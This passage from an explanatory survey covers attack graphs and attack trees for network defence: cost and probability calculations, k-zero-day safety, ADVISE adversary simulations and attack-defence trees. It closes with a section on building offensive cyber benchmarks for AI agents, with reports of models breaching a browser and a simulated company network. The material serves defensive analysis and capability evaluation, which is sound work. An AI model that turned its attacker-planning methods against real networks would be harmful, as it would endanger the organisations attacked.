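The most demanding MulVAL rule involves two machines, one that the attacker already controls and another that the first can connect to, so the number of derivations grows at most with the square of the number of machines. In the 2005 tests, the analysis took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000, about four times as long. Building the complete graph is harder. In 2006, Ou and colleagues did it for 1,000 fully connected machines, but this nearly filled the test computer's gigabyte of memory. *Practical Attack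 Graph Generation for Network Defense (2006)* introduced another compact type of graph, which grows almost in proportion to the size of a typical network.

MulVAL was also useful on a real network with about 700 users. The scanner found four known flaws on the workstations, but only one, in a software library for images, let an outsider break the policy. Exploiting the other three required access to the machine, and the administrators trusted everyone who had it. They fixed the image library and left the other flaws alone, so they didn't have to restart machines that had been running for months.

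### What the program doesn't know

Even with faster programs, accurate inputs are hard to get. A firewall can have thousands of rules, and Lippmann and Ingols warn that a scan from one address tests only a few of them. A graph built from such scans can therefore miss connections that an attacker could use. They also cite a report that an analyst needs ten minutes to several hours to work out the preconditions and results of a single attack component.

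MulVAL avoids much of this work by using broad categories, but some flaws don't fit them. In 2005, it could analyse 169 (84%) of the 202 flaws that its scanner could recognise on Red Hat Linux. It had no rules for flaws that only leak or alter information, because the public database didn't specify which information was at risk.

Modelling a new kind of system requires new facts and rules. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications in which several AI agents work together. They had to write rules for how one agent can pass a harmful instruction to another, and they started a catalogue of flaws in language models because no standard one existed. As with Phillips and Swiler's templates, the program can derive only the kinds of steps that the rules describe.

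### Short paths and cheap paths

Suppose an attacker in the company's graph must spend $5,000 to exploit the web server, $1,500 to trick the laptop's owner, $500 to log in to the laptop, $2,000 to find the password and $500 to read the database. The path through the web server is the shortest, with three steps, but costs $7,500. The path through the laptop has four steps and costs $4,500. An analyst who counted steps would expect the attacker to go through the web server, but an attacker trying to spend the least would go through the laptop.

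When each node is a state of the network and the weights are costs, standard route-finding algorithms quickly find the path with the lowest total cost. They can also find the path most likely to succeed if the steps are independent. Giving each step the weight −log *p*, where *p* is its probability of success, turns the product of the probabilities into a sum, so the path with the smallest total weight has the highest probability.

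Phillips and Swiler doubted that estimates would be accurate enough to justify looking only at the best path, so they recommended finding every path within some margin of the best. Steps that many of these paths share are probably weak points, even if the estimates are slightly wrong.

Attack costs are harder to calculate in a compact graph like MulVAL's. Reading the database requires control of a machine and the password. Through the web server, control costs $5,000 and the password costs $7,000, which includes the same $5,000 because the attacker has to take over the server before searching it. Adding both amounts to the final $500 gives $12,500, but the true cost is $7,500. The sum counts the server exploit twice, just as the tree in the previous section counted the administrator's bribe twice. MulVAL's graph is small because it doesn't list every sequence of steps, so a program that prices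 whole attacks has to recover those sequences.

### Counting paths

The number of attack paths in a network is a poor guide to how secure it is. If a network has ten layers with two interchangeable machines in each, and an attacker has to take over one machine per layer, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through only 20 machines. Adding a third identical machine to one layer would raise the total to 1,536 but make the attacker's task hardly any easier. All of these paths might also end in the same almost impossible step, which would make the network hard to attack despite their number.

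Counting paths can also be slow. *Scalable Security Model Generation and Analysis Using k-importance Measures (2013)* notes that even a compact graph can contain exponentially many paths. Before Ou and colleagues built complete graphs, their software listed each attack path separately, and the list became unmanageable on a real network of 20 machines.

Another measure, mean effort to failure, is the average effort that an attacker without a map of the system would spend before reaching the goal, including effort wasted on dead ends. Phillips and Swiler report that Rodolphe Ortalo and colleagues tested this measure and found it more useful than the shortest path or the number of paths. But Ortalo's team couldn't always calculate it, even for fairly small graphs. Idika observed in *Characterizing and aggregating attack graph-based security metric* that researchers had proposed many measures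 of this kind without analysing how the measures respond to security incidents.

### The smallest set of fixes

To block every path with the fewest repairs, a defender looks for the smallest set of steps that includes at least one from each path. In the company's graph, that set contains only one step, "find the password".

If the attacker can also exploit a flaw in the database's login check from either machine, the company needs two repairs. It could delete the password copies and repair the login check, or it could secure both the web server and the laptop.

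Jha and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, for which no known method is fast on every large case. They offer a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each stage and guarantees a limit on how far its answer can be from the best one. When repairs have different prices, Phillips and Swiler suggest repeatedly choosing the one that makes attacks hardest per dollar.

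Finding a set with no unnecessary repairs is much easier. In the original company, securing the web server and training the laptop's owner not to reveal the login would together block both paths. Neither would be enough alone, although a different repair would block both paths by itself. Sheyner's team describes a quick procedure that adds steps to a list until blocking all of them stops the attacker. The list can still include unnecessary steps, so the analyst should try removing each one before paying for the repairs.

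### Attackers who choose as they go

The lowest-cost path calculation treats the attacker's route as fixed in advance. Sheyner's team also calculated the chance of success for an attacker who checks the current state after each step and chooses the best next action. They treated the graph as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions with uncertain results. The program gives a value of 1 to every state in which the attacker has reached the goal, then works backwards, giving each earlier state the value of the best action available there. The value of the starting state is the attacker's chance of success.

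In their example, the attacker wants to control a database machine without setting off an alarm. The best plan starts with an attack on another machine, which the detection system detects 80% of the time. The system can't detect anything the attacker does after that, so the chance of success is 20%. A sensor on the link between the two machines would cut it to 2.5%, while a sensor on the database machine would cut it only to 16%. The position of a sensor matters because the attacker can change plans to avoid it, and the calculation takes this into account. The team chose the detection rates arbitrarily, so these figures illustrate the method and don't describe a real network.

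### Paths that share a step

Attack paths that share a step are not independent, so the error that the previous section found in lists of attacks can also occur in graphs. Suppose an attacker takes over the company's web server with probability 0.2. From there, the attacker can either find the password or exploit a flaw in the database's login check, and each of these works with probability 0.9. (Ignore the laptop for now.)

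Each path succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Treating the two paths as independent gives

1 − (1 − 0.18)² ≈ 0.33.

The true figure can't exceed 0.2, the chance that the attacker gains control of the web server. With ten such ways from the server to the database, the same calculation would give 0.86. The correct method considers the server first. If the attacker controls it, at least one of the two ways works with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, so the chance of reaching the database is 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198.

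Multiplying probabilities can also give too low a figure. Reading the database with the password requires control of the server (probability 0.2) and knowledge of the password (probability 0.18), which multiply to 0.036. But an attacker can get the password only from the server, so one who knows the password already controls the server. The correct probability is therefore 0.18, five times the product.

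A Bayesian attack graph avoids both errors. Marcel Frigault and Lingyu Wang proposed this approach in 2008. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its parents, the nodes that lead directly to it. If *x*₁, …, *xₙ* are the nodes, the probability of any complete situation is

*P*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*) = *P*(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × *P*(*xₙ* | parents of *xₙ*).

The program adds up the probabilities of all the situations in which the attacker reaches the goal. In the example, the attacker either controls the web server, which contributes 0.2 × 0.99, or does not, which contributes 0.8 × 0, so the total is again 0.198.

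An analyst can also update the graph during an attack. If an investigation confirms that the attacker controls the web server, the chance that the database will be compromised rises from 19.8% to 99%. If the analyst instead learns for certain that the attacker failed to get the password, the chance that the attacker ever controlled the server drops from 20% to about 2%. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray developed this updating method in 2012 and combined it with a method for choosing defences within a budget.

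Attack graphs often contain loops, which Bayesian networks don't allow. For example, an attacker who controls a machine can change its files, and changing its files may let an attacker take control of it. Ou and colleagues show that deleting every arrow that points back to an earlier node can remove a real attack path, so the program has to check which arrows are redundant. Exact calculation can also become very slow on large graphs with many shared nodes.

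The graph includes only the dependencies that someone has drawn. If two servers run the same software, an exploit that fails on one will probably fail on the other, and the graph needs a common parent to represent this. Phillips and Swiler suggested a similar correction for attacks that require two users' accounts, which was to treat access to both as a single event, because an attacker who can get into one can often get into the other.

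### Are severity scores probabilities?

A Bayesian attack graph needs a probability for every step, and a large network may have thousands of steps. Many researchers take these probabilities from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The scores are public and free, but they were not designed to be probabilities, and using them that way leads to errors.

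The simplest conversion divides the score by 10. This can give different success probabilities to two flaws that an attacker can exploit over the internet with equal ease and without logging in. If one exposes some of a machine's data and the other gives complete control, they score 5.0 and 10.0 under version 2 of CVSS, so the conversion gives probabilities of 50% and 100%. The scores differ only because the second flaw does more damage, which doesn't affect the chance that the exploit works.

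Poolsappasit and colleagues avoid this error by using only the parts of the score that describe how hard a flaw is to exploit:

*p* = 2 × access × complexity × authentication

For a flaw that is easy to exploit over the internet without a login, version 2 sets these values at 1.0, 0.71 and 0.704, which gives a probability of 0.9997. At that rate, an attacker who had to exploit ten such flaws in a row would still succeed more than 99% of the time. The formula has no term for whether a working exploit exists, how skilled the attacker is or whether a defender might intervene.

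If the attacker must already have access to the machine, the first value falls from 1.0 to 0.395, and the probability falls to 0.39. The reduction accounts for the work of getting access, which makes sense when a flaw is considered alone. An attack graph already includes that work as an earlier step, so the formula counts it twice.

The formula can help rank similar flaws by how easy they are to exploit, but it can't support a claim that an attacker has, say, a 30% chance of reaching a database. You can also tell little about a path from the severity of a single flaw on it. On a synthetic network, *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) raised the severity ratings of three flaws from medium to critical because together they opened a route to full control.

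Phillips and Swiler had suggested better sources in 1998, including expert judgement, records of past attacks and experiments. They proposed putting test systems on the internet, challenging security specialists to break in and counting how often the specialists succeeded. Such experiments measure success directly, but only for the people who take part and the systems they attack.

### Counting unknown flaws

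All these methods start from known flaws, so a network with no known flaws can look safe. In 2005, Ou and colleagues asked whether a network would stay secure if two new flaws became public. MulVAL can test this by adding a hypothetical flaw to a program and checking whether an attack becomes possible, then repeating the test for every program or pair of programs. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, it took 12 seconds to test every single flaw and 273 seconds to test every pair. The time needed grows quickly for larger groups, because 20 programs form 190 pairs but 1,140 groups of three.

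In 2010, Lingyu Wang and colleagues turned the same idea into a measure called *k*-zero-day safety. A zero-day flaw is one that the defenders don't yet know about. The measure is the smallest number of different zero-day flaws that an attacker would need to reach the goal, assuming that any service on the network might have one. If that number is at least *k*, the network is *k*-zero-day safe. Known flaws don't add to the count because the attacker can already use them.

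The count for the fictional company rises as it improves its defences:

| State of the network | Cheapest route in unknown flaws | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | Exploit the known flaw in the web server and find the password | 0 |
| Web server repaired | Trick the laptop's owner and find the password | 0 |
| Outside logins to the laptop also blocked | Use an unknown flaw in the web server and find the password | 1 |
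| Password copies also deleted | Use unknown flaws in the web server and in the database's login check | 2 |

Repairing the web server doesn't change the count at first, because the route through the laptop needs no software flaw. The count in the last row also depends on the two machines running different software. If a single flaw in a shared component would compromise both machines, the count falls back to 1. A company therefore scores better on this measure if it uses varied software and places several separate barriers in front of its data.

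This measure is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to describe an unknown flaw in advance or guess how likely it is. Finding the exact count is hard on large networks, but checking whether a network can withstand one or two unknown flaws is usually practical.

The analyst still has to list the machines, services and connections correctly, because the method can't count a flaw in a forgotten server or follow a connection that nobody recorded. The analyst also has to decide in advance what a flaw could let an attacker do, such as take control of the machine that runs the service. The method includes routes that need no software flaw only if somebody thought of them. If the analyst had left out the possibility of tricking the laptop's owner, the second row of the table would show 1 instead of 0.

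The measure also treats every unknown flaw as equally hard to find. A flaw in an obscure program that nobody has checked counts as much as a flaw in one that specialists have examined for years, so a route that needs two easy flaws looks safer than one that needs a single very difficult flaw. The count doesn't measure how much protection the network gains when an attacker needs one more flaw. If finding a usable flaw costs $500,000, raising the count from 1 to 2 adds $500,000 to the cost of an attack. If the attacker has an AI agent that can find one for $1,000, the same change adds only $1,000.

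## How are an attacker's goals, skills and budget written into the model?

The effort assigned to finding an unknown flaw depends on the attacker, as do most other numbers in an attack graph. Phillips and Swiler's attacker profile covered what an attacker has, such as skills, tools and money. In 2011, LeMay, Ford and colleagues, in *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*, added what the attacker wants and would rather avoid. Their method, ADVISE, simulates a particular attacker who chooses a step, sees the result and then chooses again.

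### What a step carries

An ADVISE model has two halves, one for the system and one for the attacker. The system half is an "attack execution graph", which contains five kinds of element:

- attack steps
- access, such as being on the internet, inside a building or on an internal network
- knowledge, such as a password
- skills, such as the ability to break into a particular kind of software
- goals, such as reading confidential data

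As in other attack graphs, arrows link each step to what it needs and what it can change. The state of the attack consists of the attacker's access, knowledge and achieved goals, and it changes as the attacker makes progress.

Each step also has a time, a cost, a set of possible outcomes and a chance of detection. Sanders (2012), in *Making Sound Design Decisions Using Quantitative Security Metrics*, gives sample values for breaking into a company through its VPN, the service that lets staff connect from outside:

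| Property of the step | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Precondition | Internet access, plus either a VPN login or skill at exploiting the VPN |
| Time | 5 hours |
| Cost | $1,000, whether or not the attempt works |
| Chance of success | 90% if the attacker's skill is above 0.8, otherwise 50% |
| Chance of detection | 1% after a success, 20% after a failure |
| Effect | Success gives access to the network; failure changes nothing |

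Every graph also contains a "do-nothing" step, which normally has no cost and no risk. It lets the simulated attacker decide that the system isn't worth attacking.

### The adversary profile

The other half of the model is a profile of the attacker. It lists the access and knowledge the attacker starts with, a level from 0 to 1 for each skill, and the monetary value of each goal. A disgruntled employee, for example, starts with more access than an outsider. The profile also has three weights, *w*₍C₎, *w*₍P₎ and *w*₍D₎, for how much the attacker cares about low cost, high payoff and avoiding detection.

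Dollars and probabilities can't be added directly, so three utility functions first convert them to a scale from 0 (bad for the attacker) to 1 (good). In Sanders's example, a cost of *c* dollars becomes 1 − *c*/10,000, a payoff of *p* dollars becomes *p*/10,000, and a detection probability *d* becomes 1 − *d*. The attractiveness of a step is then

attractiveness = *w*₍C₎ × *U*₍C₎(cost) + *w*₍P₎ × *U*₍P₎(expected payoff) + *w*₍D₎ × *U*₍D₎(expected detection).

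The expected values are averages over the step's possible outcomes. The attacker takes the available step with the highest score and picks at random if several tie.

An analyst can make expensive steps unattractive but can't set a hard spending limit, because the state in LeMay and colleagues' definition doesn't include a running total of what the attacker has spent. They suggest a utility function that flattens out at high costs for a poor attacker, to whom $2.01 million and $2.05 million are equally impossible. But if a step fails and changes nothing, the attacker faces the same choice as before and makes it again. At a 50% success rate, the VPN step takes two attempts and costs $2,000 on average, and an unlucky attacker can keep paying for as long as the simulation runs.

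### Breaking in remotely or in person

LeMay and colleagues introduce the method with a choice between two ways into a corporate network, through the VPN or by physically entering the building. Sanders gives figures for the VPN route and values seeing the network's contents at $5,000. For the physical route, suppose an attempt costs $200, succeeds 80% of the time and carries a 30% risk of detection whether it succeeds or fails.

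Two of the attackers from LeMay and colleagues' case study would choose differently. The nation-state gives weights of 0.01 to cost, 0.40 to payoff and 0.59 to detection, while the disgruntled employee gives them 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10. This example assumes that the nation-state's VPN skill is above 0.8, the employee's is 0.3, and both can get to the building.

For the nation-state, the VPN has an expected payoff of 0.9 × $5,000 = $4,500 and an expected detection probability of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. Its attractiveness is therefore

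0.01 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.59 × 0.971 ≈ 0.76.

The same calculation gives the other scores:

| Attacker | VPN | In person | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Employee | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The nation-state goes through the VPN. If the company closed the VPN, the nation-state would do nothing rather than run a 30% risk. The employee chooses to walk in, but with the nation-state's skill and the same preferences, the employee's score for the VPN would rise to 0.68, just enough to make the employee choose it. An AI agent that supplied the missing skill would have this effect, so such a model can represent uplift as a change in the attacker's profile. It could also represent uplift as a lower cost for the step, if evaluators can measure what an agent's attempts cost.

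### Looking several steps ahead

An attacker who considers only the next step will fail to find most real attacks, because the early steps usually bring no reward. ADVISE, by LeMay and colleagues, therefore gives each attacker a planning horizon *N*, the number of steps the attacker can plan ahead.

The program builds a tree of every state the attacker could reach in *N* steps, including the states that follow failures. It then works backward from the final states. In each state it keeps only the most attractive step, and it uses that step's expected cost, payoff and detection risk to evaluate the choice before it. It adds up the costs of successive steps, while the payoff depends on the goals achieved by the end of the *N* steps. If one step has a detection probability of *d*₁ and the next has *d*₂, the combined probability is 1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂).

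Sanders gives an example in which the first step costs $1,000, succeeds 90% of the time and earns nothing. A second step costs $500 and has an 80% chance of earning $10,000. His results fit weights of 0.2 for cost, 0.7 for payoff and 0.1 for detection. If the attacker looks only one step ahead (a horizon of one), the first step scores 0.28 and doing nothing scores 0.30, so the attacker does nothing. With a horizon of two, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $7,200 and the expected cost is $1,000 + 0.9 × $500 = $1,450. This raises the first step's score to 0.77, so the attacker takes it.

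A system can therefore look safe just because its most valuable data is five steps away and the analyst set the horizon at four. A longer horizon would help, but the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. Ford, Keefe and colleagues tested a small model in *Implementing the ADVISE Security Modeling Formalism in Möbius*, and each extra step of look-ahead made the tree four times as large. At a horizon of nine, the simulation took 18,456 seconds, or just over five hours. Storing the attacker's decision in each state and the results for repeated parts of the tree cut this to 0.57 seconds. Those savings depend on the attacker returning to the same states, so a large network with many independent routes would benefit less than this model, which had only eight attack steps.

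Long horizons can also lead an attacker to put off starting, because waiting carries no penalty and a big reward several steps away will still be there later. Mobius' *ADVISE Atomic Formalism*, part of the software's documentation, recommends discounting future steps when this happens.

The original rule for choosing steps can also pick the wrong one. If the first step carries a 90% risk of detection and the second a 50% risk, the second raises the total risk only from 90% to 95%. But the program counts the full 50 points when it compares options for that step, so it may discard a profitable option as too dangerous. Sanders acknowledges that the rule isn't always optimal when it combines costs, which add, with detection risks, which multiply. He solves this by using the logarithm of the chance of staying undetected, because logarithms of probabilities add as costs do. *A generalized adversary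 decision algorithm and analytic solution methods for advise models* (Ford, 2012) also generalised the decision rule and removed some restrictions on the attacker's profile.

### Five attackers and two networks

After the attacker chooses a step, the program draws the step's duration and outcome at random and updates the state. This process repeats until a set time runs out. From thousands of runs, an analyst can estimate the probability that the attacker has reached a goal by the end, the average time the system spends in a given state, how often the attacker tries a given step, and the probability that an event happens at least once. The number of attempts at each step shows which route the attacker prefers.

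LeMay and colleagues tried this on two designs of a control system of the kind that runs power grids and pipelines. In the first, a firewall separates the office network from the control network, and the database of past measurements sits on the office network. The second moves the database to a buffer network, or DMZ, between the two. The graph of the first design has 18 attack steps, eight kinds of access, four items of knowledge, two skills and five goals. The graph of the second has two more attack steps and one more kind of access.

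All five attackers had a planning horizon of four steps, and the simulation covered 500 minutes. The terrorist organisation wanted to run its own code on the control server, and the other four wanted the data.

| Attacker | Weights (cost, payoff, detection) | First design | With the DMZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | 0.01, 0.40, 0.59 | Gets the data | Gets the data, but more slowly |
| Lone hacker | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | Gets the data | Doesn't attack |
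| Terrorist organisation | 0.05, 0.80, 0.15 | Attacks the control server | No change |
| Disgruntled employee | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | Gets the data, much faster than the nation-state | Doesn't attack |
| Disgruntled administrator | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | Gets the data | No change |

The DMZ doesn't affect the terrorists because it isn't on their route. The employee and the administrator have identical weights, but of the two, only the administrator has the skills to reach data in the DMZ. The hacker could probably reach it too, but the extra steps make doing nothing more attractive. A plain attack graph would show the longer route to the data, but not that it deters the hacker and only delays the administrator.

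Sanders reports a second study, done with GE Research, on whether to add radio links to the automatic switches on an electricity company's poles. In the model, the radios let a hostile organisation disrupt service across the whole system, where before it had caused only local damage. An insider who operated the control system also switched from planting hidden software to causing a system-wide disruption. An analyst who modelled only the hacker would have missed both changes, because the hacker caused minor damage with or without the radios.

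### Where do the weights come from?

LeMay and colleagues say that system experts and adversary experts supply the inputs. They don't derive the weights from observed attacks. Their way of describing attackers was inspired by MORDA, an earlier method from the US National Security Agency. The weights differ between the two case studies, even though both came from the same research group. A nation-state has weights of 0.01, 0.40 and 0.59 in the first, while a foreign government has weights of 0, 0.50 and 0.50 in the second. For insiders, the weight on cost fell from 0.40 to 0.20 and the weight on payoff rose from 0.50 to 0.70.

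Converting the weights into dollars shows what such changes mean. On the scales in Sanders's example, the first nation-state would give up about $148 of expected payoff to lower its risk of detection by one percentage point, and the second would give up $100. If there were no risk of detection, the insider in the electricity study would spend $1,000 for an expected gain of only $300. The rational attacker of Buldas and colleagues would refuse, because that attacker counts a dollar of cost the same as a dollar of gain. LeMay and colleagues define the value of a goal as what it is worth to the attacker, so it should already include the satisfaction that might make a furious employee willing to lose money to hurt the company.

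The prices also depend on the scales. If a payoff had to reach $1 million, not $10,000, to count as 1, the first nation-state's price for a percentage point would be $14,750 with the same weights. An expert's weight of 0.59 for detection therefore means very little until the scales are fixed, and the expert would do better to estimate the prices directly.

Sanders argues that the alternative is worse. Companies often rely on a trusted analyst or an informal discussion among experts, and nobody can check afterwards how they reached their decision. He also argues that imperfect measures can still help a designer choose between two systems. This is a good argument for results like the terrorist's, which would be the same under almost any weights because the DMZ isn't on the route. It is weaker for the lone hacker, whose decision to stay away depends on comparing two scores, because a small change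 in the weights might reverse the result. Ford, Keefe and colleagues' software can rerun a model with different values, which would show how easily each result changes.

### What the attacker knows

In an ADVISE model, "knowledge" means secrets the attacker needs, such as passwords. The attacker knows everything else from the start, except how chance will affect the outcome of each step. Even an outsider who has never seen the network can plan around its firewalls and use the true odds and detection risks of each step within the planning horizon. Sanders calls the result "worst case" behaviour because the attacker always picks the option the decision rule rates best. But it is the worst case only for the given preferences, horizon and list of steps.

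Mean effort to failure, the average effort that an attacker without a map of the system would spend, assumes much less planning. Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche (1996), in *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security*, start from a privilege graph, in which each node is a set of privileges and each arrow is a weakness that lets someone with one set obtain another. They turn it into a Markov chain, a model in which the next move depends only on the current state. Each arrow has a success rate *λ*, equal to 1 divided by the average effort it takes. The average effort *E* still needed from state *k* is

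*E*ₖ = 1/Λ + Σ (*λ*ᵢ/Λ) × *E*ᵢ,

where Λ is the sum of the rates of all the arrows leaving *k*, and *E*ᵢ is the effort still needed after taking arrow *i*. The attacker doesn't choose a route. Easier steps are simply more likely to succeed first, whether or not they lead quickly to the goal.

Suppose that breaking into the fictional company's web server takes ten days on average, taking over the laptop takes five, and reading the database from either takes two more. The rates for the first step are 0.1 and 0.2 per day, so the average effort is 1/0.3 + 2 ≈ 5.3 days. The shortest route, through the laptop, takes seven. The average effort is lower because the calculation assumes the attacker makes progress on both machines at once. It would fall further if the company added another weak machine, while the length of the shortest route would stay the same, so it is useful for tracking how a system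 changes. *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche, 1999) describes using measures of this kind to monitor a large working system for nearly two years. But the calculation leaves out payoffs, fear of detection and the option to give up, so it gives the same result for a spy and a vandal who start with the same privileges and need the same effort for each step.

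Real attackers fall between these two, since they don't know the network at first but can investigate it. In simulated penetration testing, a program plans a break-in as a hired tester would. Jörg Hoffmann's 2015 survey of the field groups models by what is uncertain. In the simplest models, nothing is uncertain, and the attacker just looks for a good path. In the next group, the results of steps are uncertain, as in ADVISE and in the Markov decision process that Sheyner's team used. The most realistic models are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the attacker is also unsure how the network is set up. The attacker assigns a probability to each possible version of the network and updates these probabilities after every scan or failed attempt.

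In a POMDP, an attacker can benefit from gathering information before acting. Suppose a web server has a 50% chance of containing a certain flaw, an exploit for it costs $5,000 and always works if the flaw is there, and success is worth $8,000. Attacking without checking for the flaw loses $1,000 on average. If a $500 scan can reveal whether the flaw exists, the attacker can scan first and attack only when it does, for an average profit of 0.5 × $3,000 − $500 = $1,000. A model that assumes the attacker already knows whether the flaw exists leaves out the scan, so a defender can't use it to find that hiding the server's software version could prevent the attack.

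An analyst could imitate this in ADVISE by adding a scan as a step with a random result, but would have to do so for every fact the attacker is unsure of. A POMDP handles all of these facts in the same way, but requires a lot of computation. Twenty uncertain yes-or-no facts allow more than a million versions of the network, and the attacker's plan has to account for the probability of each.

### A defender who responds

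In ADVISE, the chance of detection affects which step the attacker chooses, but in the basic simulation the attacker is never caught. Detection affects what happens next only if the analyst adds an outcome for it, such as the defender cutting off the attacker's access. Ford, Keefe and colleagues let an analyst connect an ADVISE model to a separate model of other parts of the system, which could include a defender. However, the attacker doesn't take the second model into account when planning, so it can't anticipate the defender's response.

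Attack–defence trees, which Barbara Kordy, Sjouke Mauw and colleagues introduced in 2010, put both sides in one diagram. Any attack node can have a countermeasure attached to it, and the attacker can have an answer to the countermeasure, which the defender can counter in turn. Both sides' nodes can also split into AND and OR branches. Part of the fictional company's tree could look like this:

- Attacker: exploit the web server (works 80% of the time)
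  - Defender: repair the known flaw (stops the attack 90% of the time)
    - Attacker: get around the repair with another flaw (works 20% of the time)

An analyst again calculates from the bottom of the tree up. If the two chances are independent, the repair holds with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.72) ≈ 0.22. That probability would be 0.08 without the second flaw and 0.80 without the repair. Kordy and colleagues also proved that these trees are equivalent to a class of two-player games in which one side wins and the other loses.

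The tree shows who can counter what, but it doesn't model time, so it can't represent a defender who needs three hours to notice an intrusion while the attacker needs two to copy the data. ADVISE does model time but has no defender, so an analyst who wants to include that timing has to build the defender's reactions into the attack steps by hand.

### Steps that the analyst has to supply

Both methods, like mean effort to failure, limit the attacker to a fixed set of steps. In ADVISE, greater skill can make a listed step available or more likely to work, but it can't add a step to the graph. The attacker can surprise the analyst only by combining listed steps in an unexpected order, as the insider operator might have done with the radio links.

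Ford, Keefe and colleagues reply in part that an analyst can model any kind of weakness, including one in a system that doesn't exist yet, whereas tools that rely on scanners can cover only running systems. The analyst can therefore include a step such as "find an unknown flaw in the VPN" and give it a cost and a chance of success. As with *k*-zero-day safety, though, the analyst must decide in advance what the flaw would let the attacker do.

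Writing the steps by hand is also slow, which makes omissions more likely. Slides on the SoS-VO website (2016) describe a planned tool that would generate ADVISE models from a description of a system's components, for users with little expertise in security or modelling. Users would also benefit from one another's work, so a model could include steps that other analysts had thought of, though it would still lack any step that nobody had described.

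## How have attack trees and graphs been used to design tests for AI agents?

People who test AI agents can choose an attack path first and then build a network that contains it, whereas defenders draw an attack graph of a network that already exists. The testers then know at least one way to reach the goal and have a list of steps to compare with what the agent did.

### What a test has to specify

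To turn the fictional company into a test, evaluators have to choose a goal, such as reading the customer database, and the agent's starting access. An agent that starts outside the company needs four steps to reach the database through the laptop. One that starts with the owner's login needs only three, but the test won't measure whether it could have tricked the owner.

Small differences in the environment, which includes the machines, their flaws and any defenders, can change the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to break into a widely used browser. It succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack.

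An agent's tools, like the skills in an adversary profile, determine which steps it can attempt. A budget of time, money or tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) limits how many failed attempts the agent can make. An ADVISE model can't enforce a spending limit, but an evaluator can stop the run at the limit.

Evaluators also need a success condition they can check. Retrieving a string hidden in the database would show that the agent got in, but not how. ExploitGym, one of the tests that OpenAI used, consists of 869 known flaws that an agent must turn into working attacks. An attack counts only if the agent retrieves a hidden string and a second AI agent confirms that the attack used the intended flaw.

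*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) introduced MHBench, a set of 40 simulated company networks. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi et al., 2026) tested two existing agents on the network of a defence exercise in Singapore. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private set of scenarios based on real incidents.

| | ExploitGym | MHBench | Singapore trial | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Run code on the target without permission | Copy data from key machines or gain full control of them | Take over the account that administers the whole network | Varies by scenario |
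| Starting access | Source code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it | A machine outside the network | A machine that can reach the internet-facing part of the network | Not published |
| Environment | One target program, no internet | 22 to 50 machines, no defenders | 46 machines in four compartments | Simulated companies with monitoring tools and, in some cases, staff |
| Tools | Materials for building the program, but no installing of extra software | Ordinary commands or a special toolkit | Ordinary commands, but no password guessing | Not published, except that there is no public internet access |
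| Budget | Limited tokens, unlimited time | 75 minutes per attempt, five attempts | No stated limit; technical faults ended the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours | Not published |
| Success | The hidden string, obtained through the intended flaw | At least one key asset captured in any attempt | The furthest stage reached | Exact conditions not published |

How a test defines success can matter as much as the network it uses. AISI's simulated company intrusion, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 completed all of them in 2 of 10 attempts. The model would pass under MHBench's rule, which requires only one success, but would score 20% if its attempts were averaged.

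Unlike FrontierCyber, all of these tests depend on somebody already knowing a solution. This makes them easy to repeat, but, as Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out, it also limits them to paths that somebody planted or documented.

### Scenarios drawn from real incidents

To build a CyScenarioBench scenario, Irregular studies a real incident and extracts the attacker's decisions and constraints. It turns these into an attack tree, then builds a new environment that resembles a real organisation. The model can't have seen this network during training, though it may have read about the original incident.

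Irregular labels each node of the tree with the capabilities and environmental features it requires. In the fictional company, "find the password" might require the ability to search an unfamiliar machine and depend on that machine holding a copy. The trees also record preconditions, so they contain more information than Schneier's and are closer to attack graphs.

The benchmark has three levels. A task-level test covers a single action, such as exploiting the company's web server. A path-level test covers a sequence of actions along one branch of the tree, such as getting from the web server to the database. A campaign-level test covers a full attack with several possible routes, and the agent has to choose between them, recover from failures and cope with missing information. An agent that passes every task on a path but fails the path itself evidently has trouble linking the steps. Campaign-level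 tests come closest to a real attack, but Irregular notes that they are hard to design and particularly at risk of contamination, where a model has already seen the test material.

Some scenarios include steps that most cyber ranges leave out. Simulated employees, some warier than others, respond to attempts to deceive them, so a single box in an attack graph, such as "Trick the laptop's owner", could become a conversation that the agent has to keep up over several messages. In some scenarios, the agent has to pick out login details from a recording of a meeting. Monitoring tools also react to what the agent does.

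Irregular records several kinds of failure:

- losing track of earlier information
- choosing the wrong branch
- following a plan into a dead end
- failing to fix a problem when a step goes wrong

Irregular also measures how often a model assumes an impossible change in the state of the attack, for example by acting as if it controlled a machine it had never captured. A second measure is how far the model's decisions depart from the best ones available. Evaluators need a model of the attack to recognise either kind of error, because they must know which changes are possible and where each choice leads. Irregular doesn't explain how it determines the best decision, and it acknowledges that its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

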